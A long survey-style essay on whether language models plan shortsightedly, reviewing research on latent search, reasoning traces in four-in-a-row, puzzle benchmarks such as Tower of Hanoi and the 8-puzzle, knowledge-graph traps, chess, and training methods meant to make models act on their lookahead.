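In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues used a different training method and got much deeper latent search. They trained small transformers on a mix of easy and hard search problems, so the models could learn short searches first and then extend the method to longer ones. According to Xu and colleagues, models trained this way planned almost perfectly for at least 15 steps in a single pass.

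Such a search can advance more than one step per layer. Saparov and colleagues found that each layer can join stretches of the map that earlier layers have already connected, so the reachable area can grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the task became harder for their models to learn as the maps grew, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem.

The two studies are compatible. Transformers can carry out fairly deep latent search, but they rarely learn to do so if they see only hard problems and final answers. It is unclear whether large language models are trained under similar conditions. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, which could act as a natural curriculum. For a less common task, such as four-in-a-row, there may be too few examples to provide one.

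### Could latent planning explain shallow written search?

A model might write few replies because it has already considered them internally, in which case the extracted trees would understate how far it looks ahead. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that the models' moves fitted a rule that looks only one move ahead. If the models had used a deep internal search to choose those moves, the moves should have matched the results of such a search more often.

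That rule could still include a small amount of hidden lookahead. Three white pieces in a row with an empty fourth square are dangerous because White could fill that square next, so scoring them as dangerous takes White's next move into account. The immediate judgement of a position by Leela's network can include several plies of lookahead. A language model's quick estimates could also include a ply or two, even though the best-fitting rule treats them as simple judgements of the current board.

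Deeper latent search seems much less likely. The star maps are easier than four-in-a-row in some ways, because they have no opponent and the model can trace a single route backwards from a known target. Even so, most of the models failed beyond five steps. In four-in-a-row, the model doesn't know where the game will end, and each of its moves allows many replies. A model would probably need to write down long lines of play to examine them in this game. That makes it more puzzling that the long lines it does write have so little effect on its choice.

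Models' written search in four-in-a-row is broad and shallow, like their latent search on the star maps, but the causes may differ. On the star maps, writing removed the depth limit once the models had learned a suitable method, so a limit on latent planning cannot by itself explain why written search is shallow.

Researchers could test for hidden lookahead directly by repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiment on an open reasoning model playing four-in-a-row. They would pick a position where the best move depends on a reply that the trace never mentions, then alter the activations that represent the square where that reply would be played. If the model changed its move, it would have been looking further ahead than it wrote.

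## Do models plan shortsightedly in other tasks?

Models may be shortsighted in four-in-a-row for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Researchers have also tested models on puzzles, networks of facts, chess and software projects, and several of these studies report that models start to fail as tasks get longer. These failures don't by themselves show that a model chose shortsightedly, because it may have lost track of the current state or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan.

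### Does a longer puzzle need more planning?

Results on planning puzzles go out of date quickly. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested an early version of o1 on PlanBench, a set of planning problems that includes Blocksworld. The model solved about 98% of the standard Blocksworld problems, but only about 24% of larger ones that needed 20 to 40 steps. Corrêa and colleagues have since found that Gemini 3.1 Pro has caught up with conventional planners.

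*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a longer argument. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles, making each one steadily larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

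Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near that point, the models also began writing shorter traces, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

Critics blamed the test. Opus and Lawsen (2025), whose first author is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models had run out of room to write their answers. 9to5Mac (2025) quotes one model's output: "The pattern continues, but I'll stop here to save tokens."

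Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The crossing is impossible for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, yet the original study counted those cases as failures.

The second objection was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger River Crossing puzzles. The objection about length is weaker. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and no answer reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025)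 asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still struggled with about eight disks or more.

The mistakes were real but probably weren't planning mistakes, because a player can solve the Tower of Hanoi without looking ahead. On every other move, the player shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, returning to the first peg after the last. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

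When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same point. They found this surprising, because following a method should be easier than finding one. A simple explanation is that the models mainly struggled to carry out the moves.

Even a low error rate can make accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has only an 8% chance of making 255 moves without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 77%. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. The Alignment Forum critique *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* warns more broadly against overlooking mundane explanations of results like these.

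In River Crossing, too, longer solutions aren't always harder to find. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which requires almost 200 crossings. A simple procedure works: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats, so nobody ever leaves their own agent. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. These puzzles have much shorter solutions, but few sequences of crossings are safe.

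The number of moves in a puzzle's solution is a poor measure of how much planning the puzzle takes. Shojaee and colleagues' most informative result may be that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which can be solved in 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a slightly newer model, had little trouble with two-seat boats.

### Sliding tiles one move at a time

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models the same 50 random 8-puzzles and didn't let them run code. In the 8-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, it has no short rule that gives the next move, and a puzzle's shortest solution can take up to 31 moves.

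GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles when the prompt described a search method and gave three worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle under any of the prompts, and it usually failed by making an illegal move.

The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle. Each attempt started from the last valid board, and in one version the prompt also described the error and gave the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68%. Its successful solutions averaged 49 moves, compared with a possible 21, and each took about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

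In a final test, a program listed the legal moves, the model picked one, and the program updated the board. No model solved any puzzles, although the models no longer had to keep track of the tiles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run. GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit, making about 47 moves on average for roughly six moves' worth of progress.

One would expect loops like these from a shortsighted player. Solving the 8-puzzle often requires temporarily moving a tile out of its correct place. A player who judges each board by how close the tiles are to their final places will avoid such a move, or make it and then undo it.

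However, the test was harsher than it sounds. Each request showed the model only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. The model couldn't see its earlier boards or any plan it had made, so it could avoid an immediate reversal but couldn't recognise a longer loop. The run also ended the first time a board repeated, even though a player can undo any move in this puzzle and lose only time.

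GPT-5-Thinking's result is still odd, because the model could sometimes find a complete solution when the prompt asked for one. In principle, it could have done the same in its reasoning and answered with the first move. It may have searched less because the prompt asked for only a single tile. If so, how far a model looks ahead depends partly on what the question seems to require, and a test that asks for one move at a time will underestimate how far the model can plan.

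These figures, like the Tower of Hanoi results, come from models that their developers have since replaced. They are better evidence of how models fail than of what current models can solve.

### Traps in a network of facts

Wang and colleagues designed their experiments specifically to detect myopia. Their models answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact. For example, a model might be asked which river flows through the birthplace of the composer of *The Magic Flute*. The right route goes from the opera to Mozart, then to Salzburg, then to the Salzach. But the opera also links to Vienna, where it premiered. A link to a city looks promising when the question is about a river, but a model that follows this one will end up at the Danube.

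Wang and colleagues call such a link a myopic trap. It scores among the best first steps when judged by itself, but it leads somewhere much worse than another available step. They compared four ways of choosing a link:

- The single-step method takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight best partial routes, ranked by the immediate scores collected so far.
- The lookahead method follows each link for two steps and adds up the scores.
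- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates routes of up to three steps and uses the results to judge the first link.

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
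| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

The last column is the average over three sets of questions, four models and two ways of setting up the search.

In FLARE, a language model proposes up to eight links at each point and compares whole simulated routes. An ordinary program decides which routes to explore, favouring those that have done well and those it has rarely tried, and averages their scores back to the first link. After 16 simulations, the program takes the best first link, then plans again from the new position.

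Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did with the single-step method in five of six comparisons, and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. This is good evidence that lookahead helps on this task. But the program keeps the search tree and passes values back through it, so the result doesn't show that the language model itself plans.

Wang and colleagues also forced the first step. All the methods performed about equally when they had to begin with a correct link, and all failed when they had to begin with a trap. The researchers conclude that early shortsighted choices are the main cause of failure, though they don't give figures for this test. Some of the failures were inevitable, because a link can count as a trap if the answer can't be reached from it.

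First-step traps can't explain all the differences between the methods, because beam search fell into them more often than the single-step method but still gave more correct answers.

### What the proofs establish

Wang and colleagues add three mathematical results. Each one describes an environment built to defeat a particular way of choosing.

The first concerns any method that picks the step with the highest immediate score. If the score favours step A over step B, one can build an environment where A leads to nothing and B leads to an arbitrarily large reward, so there is no limit to how badly the method can do.

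The second result extends this to beam search. If the search keeps eight partial routes, the environment has nine worthless steps that all score higher than the good one. The search then discards the good step before exploring what follows it. Keeping more routes doesn't solve the problem, because the environment can always include more decoys.

The third result is that looking one step further is enough to find the reward in the first environment.

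These proofs are correct but limited, because they allow the immediate score to be completely misleading about the future. Real scores usually give some information about what comes next. If a score reflected the true value of every position, the step with the best immediate score would always be the best step overall.

This also explains how the second result can be true even though models that considered more first moves won more games of four-in-a-row. A four-in-a-row player can list every move without having to discard any. A wider search probably helps the player notice threats it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't help a player that considers the right move and misjudges it. Even in Wang and colleagues' experiments, beam search gave more correct answers than the single-step method on all three sets of questions.

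### Is step-by-step reasoning really greedy?

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, by Wang and colleagues, defines reasoning as choosing the step with the highest immediate score. A model that writes "Vienna would give me the Danube, but the question asks about the composer's birthplace" is reasoning in the ordinary sense but doesn't fit that definition. Wang and colleagues tested non-reasoning models: Llama 3.1 8B by default in the network experiments, plus Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in the larger comparison.

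One of Wang and colleagues' own results counts against their claim that reasoning can't replace planning. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, an agent has to find and use objects to complete a chore. An agent that alternated short thoughts with actions succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained by trial and error to think before acting reached 77.4% without an outside search program, a difference of less than one task out of 200. Wang and colleagues credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, so their claim seems to depend heavily on which kind of reasoning they mean.

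Chen and colleagues' finding fills part of this gap, because the models they studied wrote out future moves but still chose myopically. Wang and colleagues' definition may therefore describe how some reasoning models choose moves in four-in-a-row, even though it poorly describes what they write.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions in chess

Chess offers a way to separate planning from memory, because models have read about millions of games. *Trapped in the past?* (2026) reports tests of several generations of GPT models on positions ranging from very common to unlike anything in ordinary games. The models played worse as positions became less familiar, and in the least familiar ones their moves were about as good as random moves. Longer reasoning helped. Newer models were better overall, but the improvement was smallest on unfamiliar positions.

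*ChessArena* (2026) had more than a dozen models play complete chess games. None beat Maia-1100, a program trained to play like an amateur, and some couldn't beat an opponent that moved at random.

Poor play in unfamiliar positions suggests that the models depended heavily on recall, but it is weaker evidence that they failed to look ahead. In such positions, a player can't rely on remembered moves or on the patterns it normally uses to judge positions quickly. A model could therefore search deeply and still choose a bad move because it misread the board or misjudged the positions it reached.

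### Choosing for the sake of later options

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared models with people in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements, such as water and earth, to discover new ones. A player can try a combination because its result is uncertain. They can also favour elements likely to be useful in many later combinations. The researchers call this usefulness empowerment, and choosing for it is a mild form of planning.

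People balanced uncertainty against empowerment, the longer-term value of a choice. Most of the models relied mainly on uncertainty and discovered less than people did, but o1 was an exception. The researchers found that uncertainty appeared in earlier layers of the models than empowerment. They suggest that the models choose before empowerment can influence the decision, which is what they mean by thinking "too fast". DeepSeek's reasoning model went over combinations and past attempts at much greater length, which the researchers considered closer to how people explore.

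This is one of the few studies outside board games that compare models directly with people. It suggests that shortsighted exploration was common in models that answered quickly, and that extended reasoning can reduce it.

### How can models finish tasks that take people hours?

Recent results on long tasks suggest that models are not shortsighted in every task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

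However, a model can have a long time horizon without planning far ahead. A 16-hour programming task may consist of many small pieces, and the model can run its code after each one to see whether it works. Suppose such a task has 64 steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. With no way to check its work, it would finish without an error about once in 850 attempts. If it always notices a failed step and can retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the model can complete the whole task in 53% of attempts without looking more than one step ahead.

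Notes help in a similar way. A model that writes down its goal, what it has tried and what remains doesn't need to remember a long plan. It can make a rough plan, take one step, check the result and plan again. An error in the rough plan then does little harm, because the model will replace the plan before reaching it. The 8-puzzle experiment removed nearly all of this support, leaving the model with the result of its last move and no notes.

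GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much such support can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules players have to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The best score when the games came out in March 2026 was about 0.5%.

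These results show that language models can handle some long, unfamiliar tasks, but they don't show how Astra chooses its moves. It could be looking far ahead, or learning quickly from what happens and keeping good records. Researchers would need something like the knowledge graph traps to tell the two apart.

### When mistakes can't be undone

Feedback and replanning work only if a mistake becomes visible while it can still be corrected. This varies a great deal between tasks.

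| Task | Can the player undo a bad step? | When does the damage show? |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8-puzzle | Yes | Soon, if the player tracks progress |
| Programming with good tests | Usually | When the tests run |
| Four-in-a-row | No | Often within a few plies |
| Sokoban | Often not | Sometimes many moves later |
| Household tasks in ALFWorld | Sometimes not | Sometimes only near the end |

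In the first two rows, a shortsighted player can reach a solution by trial and error. In the others, they have to foresee the damage before they act. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner can see clearly that it is stuck, but only after the push. Someone who deletes the only copy of a file, or runs a year-long experiment without a control group, also learns of the mistake too late.

Replanning after every step doesn't remove this problem, because each new plan has the same blind spot. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this too. Suppose a task has H steps, a planner looks k steps ahead, and no single step is worth more than R. They describe environments in which the planner falls short of the best possible total by at least:

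$$R \times \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. In a 21-step task, a planner that looks one step ahead can miss ten rewards, and one that looks three steps ahead, FLARE's usual depth, can miss five. Each missed reward lies just beyond how far the planner looks.

Like the other proofs, this one assumes that the quick estimate at the end of the search gives no useful guidance. A good estimate can reflect dangers beyond the search, just as a chess player may avoid exposing the king without calculating the attack that would follow.

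## Why might models ignore their own lookahead, and can training change that?

In four-in-a-row, reasoning models wrote out later moves and replies but chose as if they had looked only at the position after their own move. Chen and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for this, and the work of Kambhampati's group suggests a fifth. Several could be true at once, and each calls for a different kind of training.

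### Do values get lost in a long text?

Minimax uses the value at the end of each line to choose a move. In a reasoning trace, that value may be thousands of tokens away from the decision, with descriptions of the board in between. Chen and colleagues suggest that a transformer's attention may not reliably carry values back when they are scattered across a long text.

As a check, the researchers fitted a rule of choice to each language model's moves and estimated how much weight the model gave to deeper positions, from 0 (none) to 1 (full minimax). They tried two ways of scoring positions. With the more general one, the weight was zero for ten of the 13 language models in this analysis. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.44 at medium reasoning effort and 0.21 at high effort, where the model writes more. This fits the idea that values get lost in longer traces, but it is a single comparison, and the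 weight was near zero at both settings with the other way of scoring.

A model could avoid the problem by ending each line with a verdict, such as "(1,4) loses", and then comparing the verdicts. When Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the traces to see which ones affected the move, they could have missed such verdicts, because they counted any paragraph that named only the first move as shallow, even one that summed up a long line. But if the models had chosen moves using verdicts from deep lines, their moves should have fitted minimax better than they did.

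Transformers can learn to carry values back up a search tree. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained one to write out a small tree, work back through it and choose a move, all in one response. Their model saw many worked examples of this, while an ordinary reasoning model has probably seen few. If a reasoning model does lose values, it is probably because it never learned to carry them back, rather than because of a limit of the architecture.

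### Are rules of thumb good enough?

A four-in-a-row player can do fairly well by completing a four, blocking an opponent's three and otherwise building towards the centre. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned rules like these instead of minimax. Whether such shortcuts hurt performance much depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for features of a task's rewards and rules that limit how much a planner loses by looking less far ahead, even when it represents the task accurately.

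A network can play chess very well without searching. Before Schultz and colleagues added any search, their network reached an estimated rating of 2923, level with an earlier network that played at grandmaster strength. It estimated the chance of winning after each legal move and picked the move with the highest chance, which is a myopic choice with an excellent heuristic. But it had learned to make these estimates from Stockfish, a chess program that searches deeply, so they contained the results of Stockfish's lookahead. The models in the four-in-a-row tournament had no comparable training.

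Search also seems to matter more in games like four-in-a-row than in chess. Schultz and colleagues added a program that explored 100 lines of play before each move. Over the same basic version of the network, this gained 118 Elo points in chess and 244 in Connect Four, equivalent to expected scores of about 66% and 80% against the weaker version. Part of each gain came from a better way of reading the network's estimates, which was worth 50 points in chess. Even so, a well-trained network still had a lot to gain from looking ahead in Connect Four, a close relative of four-in-a-row. Rules of thumb may explain how models get by without lookahead, but lookahead would probably still help them.

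### Is it sensible to distrust a long line?

Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring deep lines may be the right choice for a model that often makes mistakes when it imagines future positions. If each simulated ply is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never cancel out, a line of d plies is right with probability:

$$P(\text{line is right}) = p^d$$

At p = 0.8, a four-ply line is right 41% of the time. At 0.95, it is right 81% of the time.

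A line that is right 41% of the time may still be worth using, depending on the alternative. Suppose a model is choosing between two moves, and a line containing a mistake is no better than a coin toss. Following the less reliable line then leads to the better move about 70% of the time (41% plus half of the remaining 59%), and following the more reliable one does so about 91% of the time. If the model's quick judgement is right 75% of the time, it should ignore the first line and follow the second.

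Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out a more general version of this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent estimates the rules of its environment from limited experience, then plans using those estimates. How far it looks ahead depends on a discount factor, γ, which makes a reward t steps away count for only γᵗ of its value. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward, while at γ = 0.99, rewards about 100 steps away still matter.

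The task has its own discount factor, γ_eval, which determines how well the agent has really done, but the agent may plan with a smaller one. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with perfect planning is no more than:

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

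Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives one action for every state, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be the best at a given γ.

The first term is the loss from not looking far enough ahead, and it disappears as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model of the world. It grows with γ, partly because a longer horizon lets more policies look best. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. Only one of them can be best at γ = 0, provided no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, but at least 256 can be at a high enough γ. With so many candidates and little data, the agent may pick a policy that looks best only by chance.

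Raising γ shrinks one term and increases the other, so the best γ is usually in between, and it rises as the agent gathers more data. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that controls simulated machines. The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 9% to 86% worse than at the usual six steps.

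This argument applies only loosely to four-in-a-row. Jiang and colleagues' agent doesn't know how its environment works, while a language model has the rules. The language model's mistakes would come from losing track of the pieces or guessing the wrong reply. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the models' imagined positions were correct, so 0.8 and 0.95 are only illustrations. More accurate tracking is clearly possible, since Schultz and colleagues' network updated the chessboard correctly 99.6% of the time, even in random positions unlike any real game. At that rate, it would keep track of the board through four plies 98% of the time.

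Distrusting lookahead is also sensible only where the lookahead is unreliable. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a planning method that sets the horizon for each situation according to how much error has built up nearby. People also rely less on lookahead as the future becomes less predictable. Language models seem less selective. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could call a tool to simulate the results of an action. Many rarely used it, even when it improved their foresight, and larger or more capable models were more reluctant. Some agents overrode the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning. That looks more like too much trust in quick judgement than reasonable caution about simulation.

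### Does unused text cost anything?

Training usually rewards only the answer, so when a good move follows a useless five-ply line, training reinforces the line too. Chen and colleagues argue that people have a reason to stop thinking because it takes effort, but models have no such reason, so deliberation that doesn't affect the decision can persist. They cite research on overthinking, where models reason at length about trivial questions, and on rational metareasoning, which tries to make models reason only when the benefit justifies the extra computation.

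The lack of a penalty for writing unused lookahead explains why it survives training, but not why the model doesn't use it. If writing the lookahead carries no penalty and using it would improve the model's choice, training on results should gradually teach the model to rely on it. One of the other explanations is therefore needed as well.

It also suggests penalizing a model for every token, which would probably make it write fewer pointless lines. Its traces would then show more accurately how it chooses, but it would still choose myopically.

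### Is the search only an imitation?

Game commentary is full of sentences such as "if White takes, Black recaptures", and a model can learn to write them without learning to use them to choose a move. Kambhampati's group holds a similar view. *Beyond Semantics* accepts that traces help models perform and that researchers may find the mechanism, but it denies that the text must mean the same thing to the model as to a reader.

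In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found some evidence for imitation when they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to play chess. One of their datasets described alpha-beta searches in ordinary English. Alpha-beta pruning is a form of minimax that skips branches that can't change the result. A program based on Stockfish generated the descriptions, so the moves and values were accurate, but training on them was still detrimental.

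To find out why, they trained a much smaller model on each dataset and tested it on text it hadn't seen. After training on the search descriptions, it gave more than 99.5% probability to 71% of the tokens, compared with 24% for a dataset of bare moves and values. The model had quickly memorised the stock phrases that introduced and connected the moves. The tokens it remained unsure about often gave a move or a value, which is where the actual search takes place. A model can therefore become very good at predicting the wording of a search while learning little about how to search.

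However, when Chen and colleagues deleted everything about the chosen move from a four-in-a-row trace, the model often changed its move, so the discussion of the first moves affects the choice. Imitation can explain at most the deeper lines.

Even the deeper lines might not do what they appear to do. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens as a store of intermediate results, which the network needs because it computes each token in a separate step. On this view, researchers should ask what information the tokens carry forward, regardless of their meaning in English. For example, a line about White's replies could help a model keep track of which squares are empty rather than look ahead.

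### How could researchers tell these explanations apart?

All five explanations predict that deleting deep lines will have little effect, so that experiment can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for other interventions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Values get lost | A one-sentence summary of each line, placed just before the decision, makes the model use it | Train on examples that carry values back |
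| Rules of thumb | The model starts to use lookahead after training on positions where the rules lose | Choose harder training positions |
| Distrust | The model uses its lines more when a program supplies the correct board after each imagined move | Improve the simulation |
| No cost | A small charge per token removes the deep lines first, and play gets no worse | Charge for length |
| Imitation | Asking for commentary in a different style changes the depth of the lines but not the moves | Check the moves, not the text |

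The evidence so far suggests a combination of causes. A model could learn the form of game analysis from its training text, win often enough by watching for threats, never learn to use its evaluations of future positions to choose its current move, and face no penalty for the extra writing. The evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that models ignore their lookahead out of sensible distrust, because agents with a simulation tool neglected it even when it helped.

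### Training on searches that include mistakes

Language models mostly learn from finished solutions, which leave out the failed attempts. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a transformer from scratch on complete searches written out as text, including dead ends and backtracking. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a simplified search might read:

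> 3 + 5 = 8, 8 + 7 = 15, not 22. Go back. 3 × 5 = 15, 15 + 7 = 22. Solved.

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the dataset contained 500,000 searches, only 57% of which found a correct solution. The model trained on it still searched 25% more accurately than models trained only on the best path to each answer.

Full searches quickly become too long for a model to process. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues kept them short by using rules of thumb to explore fewer branches, which reduced performance somewhat.

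A model also can't easily ignore its search in Countdown, because the answer is a sequence of steps that it copies from that search. In four-in-a-row, the answer is a single square, which a model can name without examining any line of play. Success at Countdown is therefore only weak evidence that the same training would make a game-playing model act on its lookahead.

### Teaching a model to run minimax

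Schultz and colleagues dealt with the harder case, where a model must compare lines of play against an opponent. They started with a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained only on text records of chess, a chess variant, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it could write the board after a move, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each one.

They then trained it further on minimax trees written out as text. The prompt sets the depth and breadth of the search. The model lists the moves with their values, takes the most promising ones and writes the board after each. It then evaluates the replies and works back to choose a move. In one chess position, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After looking one step further along three lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

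The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. It played stronger chess as Schultz and colleagues allowed it larger trees, up to four moves wide and two levels deeper than its immediate estimates. This is good evidence that a transformer can act on lookahead it writes. But its training differs in an important way from a reasoning model's usual training, because every move in the examples has an explicit value and the final choice follows from those values.

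Schultz and colleagues also tested an external Monte Carlo tree search, in which an ordinary program keeps the tree and uses the network to evaluate positions, much as in FLARE.

| Player | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulated lines per move | 2988 |
| With 500 | 3131 |
| With 2,000 | 3209 |
| Stockfish, strongest version tested | 3474 |

The ratings are rough because they come from a scale for fast games, which the network with search would be too slow to play. As with FLARE, the gain doesn't show that the network itself can carry values back.

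Both methods depend on large numbers of positions that a strong game program has already evaluated. Few everyday tasks have anything equivalent. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to produce such evaluations for ordinary conversation, and their network handles only games and can't converse.

### Best moves or best lines?

Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied a model closer to an ordinary reasoning model, because it explained its chess moves in English. They compared two kinds of initial training. In one, the model saw a position and the best move. In the other, it saw the best line of play, four to six plies long, and how much the position would improve. They then trained both versions further by rewarding correct answers.

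The two versions ended up about equally strong, but the one trained on best moves often gave reasoning that didn't match the move it then played. This mismatch developed during the reward stage. The version trained on lines mostly gave reasoning that matched its moves, and its training was more stable. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on whole lines taught the model how positions develop and how good they are, while the other version learned to pick good moves but not to explain them.

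The paper calls consistent reasoning "faithful", but its test for this was whether another language model judged that the trace agreed with the answer. A model could pass that test by choosing a move first and then writing a line to match it. A better test of whether the move depends on the line would be to change a reply in the line and see whether the move changes.

The result gives some support to *Beyond Semantics*, which argues that traces don't need to be meaningful if the only aim is better performance. The strongest model had both kinds of training, one after the other. It beat GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in the four-in-a-row tournament, on several chess tests but played poorly against OpenAI's o3 in full games.

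### What does rewarding results teach a model?

If rewarding good moves were enough to teach lookahead, models would learn to look further ahead during this stage of training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) could check this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because their small chess models reasoned entirely in moves. Each trace listed several possible continuations, which the researchers could turn directly into a tree. After reasoning, a model earned a reward only if it played every move of the puzzle's solution correctly.

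In the two training runs that Shen and colleagues analysed in detail, the models began to consider more alternatives, but their maximum search depth stayed about the same. They proposed better moves, predicted better replies, and became more likely to choose the best candidate they had considered. They still had trouble finding continuations of more than five moves. Similarly, the tournament models that won more had considered more first moves.

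On hard puzzles, rewarding results sometimes led the model to play a correct move that it had almost never played before. In other cases, it made the model more confident in a wrong move. Rewarding results can therefore improve a model's play considerably without teaching it to search deeper, perhaps because finding better candidate moves increases the reward sooner than learning to follow long sequences of moves.

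### Rewarding the steps, and rewarding their use

One alternative is to reward intermediate steps as well as the result. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier methods that use tree search to turn one reward at the end into separate rewards along the way. In a simple version, the model finishes its answer many times from just before a step and many times from just after it:

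$$\text{credit for a step} = \text{success rate after it} - \text{success rate before it}$$

If the model succeeds 60% of the time when continuing from just before a step and 20% from just after it, the step gets a reward of −0.4. A line of play that the model ignores would get a reward of about zero, because it makes no difference to the result. Training would then no longer accidentally reinforce unused lines, though it would not teach the model to use them.

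Two methods from 2026 build lookahead into the training of agents. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a tree search in the agent's environment, compresses the result into a short explanation of why an action is good, and trains the agent on these explanations. It then improves the agent by trial and error, using simulated continuations to estimate how well things are likely to turn out. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) trains a second language model to predict the results of actions, so the agent can base its choice on imagined futures as well as its current observations. Both methods give the agent better lookahead, which would help if its problem were unreliable simulation. However, an estimate of how well an action will turn out doesn't show whether the agent's lookahead led it to choose that action.

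Chen and colleagues call for training that explicitly rewards the use of deep lookahead, but they don't specify how. One could edit a line in the model's trace so that a reply refutes the move it was going to play. The model would earn a reward for changing its move after this edit, and for keeping its move after an edit that doesn't matter. This would directly measure whether the model's move depends on its lookahead, which neither the result nor the consistency of the trace can do.

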